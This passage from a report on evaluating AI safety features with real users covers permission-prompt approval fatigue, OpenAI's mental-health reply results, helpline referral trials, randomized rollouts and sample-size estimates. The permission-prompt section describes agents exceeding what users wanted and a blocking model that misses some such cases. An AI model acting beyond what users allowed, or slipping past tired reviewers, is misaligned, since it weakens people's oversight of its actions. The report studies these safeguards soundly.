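Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer also works only if they have an answer to give. A radiologist can rate a mammogram before seeing the AI's rating, but someone asking a chatbot about a strange rash usually has no diagnosis to offer. Answering first doesn't solve the whole problem either. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, and a disclaimer still improved how they relied on the AI for the logic questions. A chatbot could ask an easier question, such as what the person would do if the chatbot weren't available, and ask it only before decisions that are hard to reverse.

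### Permission requests and approval fatigue

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as editing files, running commands or clicking through websites. Many agents ask for permission before acting. This safeguard relies on people reading each request and refusing the bad ones.

Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users approve without reading, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. A better measure would be how often users approve requests they should refuse.

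There are good reasons to expect users to approve an agent's requests carelessly. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a week, one of them harmful, and reading each properly takes 20 seconds. The user would need nearly three hours a week to catch the harmful one. With each harmless request, the user also learns that approving is safe and, through habituation, becomes more likely to overlook the next request. Hospitals had the same problem with drug safety alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

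Some people stop reviewing individual steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be supervising by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which only works if the mistake unfolds slowly enough for them to interrupt it.

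Developers have responded by asking for approval less often. If the 500 weekly requests fell to the 50 most consequential, including the harmful one, reading them all would take 17 minutes. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, asks before consequential actions such as purchases and requires the user to watch while it does some sensitive tasks. Anthropic confined its coding agent to approved files and websites, where most mistakes can do little damage. It reported in October 2025 that this had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

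Anthropic's auto mode uses another model to decide which actions to block. In the company's tests, that model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. We can't tell from the 93% approval rate whether people would do better, because that figure doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

The remaining requests should be easy to judge. Most people can't tell what they are approving when they see "Allow this command?" followed by a line of code. "Delete 214 photos from the folder Holiday 2019? You can't undo this" is clearer because it includes the action, its size and whether it is reversible. A team also has to decide which actions are consequential from the user's point of view, since an email to an employer may matter more than a £20 purchase.

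| Safeguard | Behaviour it relies on | Likely side effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | The person drops the request | Some people leave, reword the request or feel blamed | Good on dislike, moderate on what people do next |
| Partial answer that says what it omits | The person accepts general help | It may still reveal too much | Moderate, but from reviewers and not the people asking |
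| Redirection to human help | The person contacts someone | It can feel like a dismissal | Weak on whether people seek help |
| Admitting that the model doesn't know | The person checks elsewhere | Lower satisfaction, which rewards guessing | Good on satisfaction, none here on checking |
| Softened rewrite | The person accepts it as an answer | The reply drifts away from the question | Weak, from 57 employees of one company |
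| Warmth about the situation, not the relationship | A distressed person keeps talking and also turns to others | Attachment may still grow | Good that warmth can deepen attachment, none for this remedy |
| Notice and overlap before withdrawing a model | People adjust or find other support | People use a harmful model for longer | Weak, from protest posts |
| Giving one's own answer first | The person compares the two answers | Annoyance, and rejection of some good advice | Moderate, from an experiment that predates ChatGPT |
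| Approval of every step | The person reads each request | Automatic acceptance | Good that people accept most requests, weak on how many harmful ones they miss |
| Approval of consequential steps only | The person reads the few that remain | A harmful step may go ahead without a request | Good that it reduces requests, weak that it reduces harm |

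## Testing a safeguard with real users and deciding whether to keep it

Few teams have tracked what people do after seeing a safeguard, so there is little evidence of how most of these safeguards affect behaviour. To find out whether a safeguard works, a team can ask five questions, in this order.

1. Did the model behave as designed?
2. Did the user notice the safeguard?
3. Did the user understand it?
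4. Did the user act on it?
5. Did the user fare better?

Suppose a chatbot is meant to suggest a helpline to anyone who mentions suicide. If the suggestion never appears, a team has no reason to test whether people understood it, so asking the questions in order saves money. But a good result on one question is weak evidence of a good result on the next, as with the labels on AI-written messages. The order has one exception. Someone might feel better because the chatbot took them seriously, even if they never called anyone, so a team should measure how people fare even when few of them act.

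### What OpenAI's results answer

In October 2025 OpenAI published three kinds of evidence that an update to GPT-5 had improved ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations.

| Problem | Estimated fall in undesired replies in ordinary use | Automated score on hard cases, before and after | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
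| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

Every figure in the table describes what the model wrote, so the figures show only whether the model behaved as designed. They are encouraging on that point, since three methods showed that the replies got better. But OpenAI does not report whether users noticed the suggested helplines, called them or felt any better.

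The automated scores and the clinicians' ratings also differ on the size of the improvement. On psychosis and mania, the automated failure rate fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while the clinicians saw a drop of 39%. The clinicians saw the largest improvement on suicide and self-harm, where the automated failure rate fell the least (61%).

One reason for the gap is that the automated test compares the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August version did, the clinicians would have seen a smaller improvement even if they agreed with the automated judge about every reply. OpenAI doesn't give GPT-4o's automated score, so readers can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

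The judges may also have used different criteria. OpenAI used its written guides both to train the model and to track its performance. A model trained to follow a guide will tend to do better when graded against that guide than when graded by a clinician who notices something the guide left out.

The choice of test conversations could have widened the gap further. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. Suppose two models are equally good and each fails on a random 30% of conversations. If a team keeps only the conversations that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 70%, even though it is no better. Having the old model answer the same conversations again would remove this false gain. OpenAI doesn't say which model it used to pick the conversations, so this may not have happened. But any team that builds a test from past failures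 should rule it out.

### Do people contact the helpline?

No published trial seems to have followed users of a general-purpose chatbot to see whether they contacted the helpline it suggested. The closest evidence comes from two older online services.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested a safeguard on Koko, an app where people post about their troubles and other users reply. Koko randomly assigned 39,450 people to two groups as they signed up in 2017. Software flagged 1,580 of them for a post that suggested a crisis, with human moderators helping in doubtful cases. Everyone flagged got a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on using the app. The app asked the other group how likely they were to use the services, and those who weren't very likely to could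 pick a reason and read a short reply to it. For example, 42.5% of the reluctant users didn't want anyone to call the police, and could read that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

The app later asked people whether they had tried any of the services. Only 41% answered, typically about 11 hours after seeing the list. Among them, 48.9% of the group with the extra messages said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. If we assume that people who didn't answer hadn't used the services, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% range from about 1 to 8.

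That is a real attempt to find out whether people acted, but it relies on what they report. People may be more likely to say they called a helpline if a friendly bot has just encouraged them to.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, where visitors can take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. The trial included 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and said they weren't very likely to contact the helpline. The researchers asked all of them why, then showed half of them standard advice and the other half a message about their particular reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone could click either "exit" or "helpline", and the researchers recorded these clicks.

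More than a third of participants closed the page before the end. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the people with the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the control group, a difference that was not significant. People who read the tailored message did rate their chance of contacting the helpline later significantly higher than the control group did (2.78 out of 5, compared with 2.55). A team that measured only intentions would have concluded that the message worked. Some of these people may have called later, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody can check.

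The control group's result is the most surprising. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the test go on to the page about contacting the helpline, but about a third of each group in the trial did, even though the researchers had excluded the people keenest to call. This may be because volunteers for a study are more open to help and a choice between two buttons is hard to overlook. Asking people what was stopping them may also have made some reconsider. That could explain why the Koko messages seemed to work and the Dutch ones didn't, because on Koko only the group that got the extra messages was asked such a question. Jaroszewski and colleagues accept that their question may have had an effect of its own.

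A company could test this cheaply by comparing a list of services alone, the list with a question about what is stopping the person, and the list with that question and a tailored reply. The test would be worth doing because Nepal and colleagues found that today's chatbots hardly ever ask this question.

Other research on these messages is at an early stage. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, by Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), reports a randomized test on social media, where many platforms automatically show hotlines to people who search for words like "suicide". *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, by Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), covers the development and usability of a tool that responds to people's reasons for avoiding crisis services.

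Some evidence suggests that people who do call a helpline fare better. The 2026 review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone helplines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. However, several of them compared callers before and after the call, and people tend to call when they feel worst, so regression to the mean could explain some of the improvement.

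There is even less evidence on parental controls. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in September 2025, but there seem to be no public figures on how many families use them or whether their children are safer. Experience with social media suggests that few families use them. At a US Senate hearing in January 2024, Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2%, had linked their account to a parent's.

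### Comparing people with and without the safeguard

Companies often release a change to some users before others. If they choose the first users at random, the people still waiting serve as a control group. This is called a randomized rollout, and it takes little more work than an ordinary release.

The company should assign people to groups, rather than individual conversations, or someone who sees the helpline on Monday could be in the control group on Tuesday. It also has to identify at-risk users the same way in both groups, so it needs to run its detection software on the control group without showing them the safeguard. It should then compare everyone it identified in each group, including those who ignored the helpline, because people who click on it were probably more willing to seek help to begin with.

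A company can also withhold the new safeguard from a small random group of users for months after everyone else has it. Comparing the two groups shows whether the safeguard's effect lasts or fades as users get used to it, which a short rollout would not show.

When a company can't or won't assign people at random, researchers can look for a natural experiment, in which something else decides who gets the safeguard. New York's rule on chatbot reminders is an example. Suppose the share of companion chatbot users still chatting after midnight falls from 12% to 10% in New York when the rule takes effect, and from 12% to 11% in New Jersey over the same months. The rule's estimated effect is a reduction of one percentage point, assuming the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both states.

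Researchers can also estimate a safeguard's effect by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off. If a safeguard appears whenever software scores someone's risk above 0.80, people who score 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly alike, so a difference in what happens to them is probably due to the safeguard. An 18th birthday could serve as the cut-off for protections that apply only to minors, although much else changes at 18 and teenagers lie about their age. This method doesn't require taking a safeguard away from anyone who would otherwise have had it. But the result applies only to people near the cut-off, and the people at greatest risk are usually well above it.

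### Is it right to withhold a safeguard?

In the trials on Koko and the Dutch website, the control groups got the usual referral, and people who said they were very likely to seek help went straight to it. Comparing a new safeguard with the current one in this way is much easier to justify than denying half of all suicidal users a helpline number, which would be indefensible. But it means neither trial can show whether a referral is better than no referral.

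Withholding a safeguard from some users is easier to justify when it is unproven. For example, nobody knows whether reminders that a chatbot isn't human protect lonely users or upset them. A company that shows an untested reminder to everyone is also experimenting on its users, but has no control group against which to measure the effect. Still, Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that people often object to a randomized comparison of two policies even when they would accept either one for everybody.

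This argument doesn't stretch to safeguards whose value is obvious. No one should randomize whether a chatbot gives a teenager instructions for self-harm.

Consent is harder. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed research on their posts, but accepting those terms is very different from agreeing to this trial, and Harvard's review board approved only the analysis of anonymous data that Koko already had. Jaroszewski and colleagues themselves ask how much users should know about experiments on apps like this. Van der Burgt and colleagues asked for explicit consent, which is more respectful but limited their study to people willing to volunteer. A company could instead ask all its users in advance, at a calm moment, whether they would take part in tests of safety features. It should also give an outside committee the power to stop a trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

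### How many people a test needs

Suppose that 5% of at-risk users contact a helpline with the current message, and a team wants to be able to detect a rise to 7%. With the usual threshold of 5% for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.07. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80%. This gives 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 people per group.

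If 0.15% of weekly users are eligible, as in OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning, a trial would need about 2.9 million users to find 4,400 eligible people in one week, assuming the software detects all of them. Koko's classifier caught 64% of the crisis posts in a test sample, and at that rate the trial would need 4.6 million users. If the trial also relied on a survey that only 41% of people answer, it would need about 11 million.

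OpenAI could run this trial with under 2% of its weekly users. A companion app with 100,000 weekly users would find about 150 eligible people a week and would need more than six months, even if it detected every eligible person and counted no one twice. Small companies would therefore have to pool their trials.

Almost no one has enough users to measure a safeguard's effect on rarer outcomes. If 0.5% of at-risk users attempted suicide in the following month and a safeguard prevented one attempt in ten, a trial would need nearly 300,000 at-risk users per group to detect the effect. Finding that many would require almost 400 million weekly users, about half as many as ChatGPT has.

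It can be easier to test whether people feel less distressed a week later than whether they called a helpline, as long as they answer the survey. Because everyone who answers has a distress score, about 1,600 people per group are enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is fewer than the trial of helpline contact needs.

### Side effects to measure

False alarms are the easiest side effect to count. Of the 1,580 people flagged on Koko, 281 said they weren't in crisis and 264 said they had been posting about someone else, together about a third. In the test sample, 90% of the flags had been right, but that sample probably contained a larger share of crises than ordinary posts do. Some of the denials may also have been untrue, since about 41% of the people who said they weren't in crisis and answered the later question had gone on to use a crisis service.

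A safeguard can also teach people to hide what they feel. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Mitch Prinstein, a University of North Carolina psychologist who has surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils, told NPR that children use chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers". If a chatbot starts alerting parents, some of those children will stop confiding in it. This side effect is especially bad because it looks like success. When fewer people mention suicide, the company records fewer crises and fewer bad replies. To detect the problem, a team could anonymously survey both groups in a randomized rollout. If both report the same level of suicidal thoughts but the group with the safeguard mentions them less in chats, the safeguard is making people hide them.

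Some users will move to a product with fewer safeguards. From its own logs, a company can tell that they left, but not whether they switched products or stopped because they felt better. Researchers can find out by asking people which chatbots they use and following them across products.

False reassurance affects the people around the user. A parent who has turned on parental controls may stop asking their child how things are going, and a safety team that sees a score of 92% may move on to other work. The team could ask parents with and without the controls how often they talk to their child about chatbots.

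Helplines can also run out of counsellors. If about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, raising the share who contact a helpline from 5% to 7% would mean 24,000 more contacts a week worldwide. The Dutch helpline receives about 450 requests for help a day. A company should warn helplines before sending people to them, and measure how many callers get through.

Before the test begins, the team should write down the smallest benefit that would justify the safeguard and the largest side effect it would accept. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose limits that fit the results. The standard of evidence should depend on how much the safeguard could hurt people. A helpline number is easy to add and rarely hurts anyone, so it makes sense to keep it unless there is evidence of harm. An alert to a parent or the police can put someone in danger, so a company should want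 good evidence of benefit before keeping one. If the results are inconclusive, it therefore seems right to keep the helpline number and drop the alert.

### How results become rules

The simplest rule is that every new model must pass a release test. OpenAI's standard tests now cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. Release tests grade a model's replies because the model has no ordinary users to study before its release. A safeguard can therefore pass for years without anyone finding out whether it helps users.

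Companies also write documents setting out how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, to say more explicitly that models should support users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. This gives trainers and testers the same target, but models don't necessarily meet it. In SAFE-Teen, safety instructions made no difference to how models handled indirect signs of suicide risk.

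Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments show how a study with real participants can inform a release. Akbulut and colleagues explain that their methods were the basis for results in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, and since September 2025 one of these has covered harmful manipulation. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the levels. Somebody still had to judge what a change of opinion about a fictitious investment fund implies about severe real-world harm, and no experiment can make that judgement automatic. The model card and framework report also left out how often the model used manipulative cues, which the researchers published later.

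The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Akbulut and colleagues write that the code, like the AI Act, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, so companies can't fully check for it unless they keep studying users after release. A rule should therefore include which model and users its evidence came from, and when it will be retested.

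### Who should run the tests

AI companies have the users and logs they need to test a safeguard, and they can change the product themselves. Only OpenAI can randomly assign millions of ChatGPT users to two versions of a safeguard, and it can start quickly. Outside researchers who want to control a model's behaviour often have to use an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did. Their results can also arrive after the product has changed, as happened with the Oxford medical trial.

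But a company with a product to sell also decides which studies and results to publish. OpenAI's announcement gives the relative improvement that clinicians found, but not how many replies they still judged undesirable. Google DeepMind's researchers did better by publishing their judge's poor results on hard cases.

Outside groups can have a stake too. The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference in October 2026 at the University of North Carolina. *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a gathering of psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups. According to SmarterArticles, the coalition calls its own literature review "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and an official from one of the conference's partners declared "a public health emergency" at the event. The full title of the coalition's *Landmark Conference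 Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) also refers to addressing AI's psychological harms, which presupposes part of what the research is supposed to find out.

None of this makes the coalition's research unreliable, but it is a reason to hold it to the same standards as a company's, such as registering a plan in advance and promising to publish results that show no harm. The coalition agreed on seven areas for research, including acute mental illness, dependence and child development. It also plans shared research infrastructure, which could help with the pooled trials that small companies need. It seems not to have tested a product yet.

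The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more neutral. Its ARIA programme, announced in 2024, includes field testing, in which ordinary people use an AI application under realistic conditions. The pilot was mainly a trial of the method, using low-stakes tasks such as planning meals and discussing television shows without spoilers. To evaluate a safeguard, NIST would also need the company's help to create two versions of the same product, assign people to them at random and contact them afterwards.

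It is probably best for the company to run the rollout and for outside researchers to write the plan, analyse the data and publish whatever they find. Meta tried something close to this with academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its observer, praised the quality of the research but titled his 2023 assessment "Independence by permission" because the academics depended on Meta for access and for knowledge of what data existed. A regulator could reduce that dependence by requiring large companies to run such trials and give outside researchers the data, so that a company could not cancel a study because it expected bad results.
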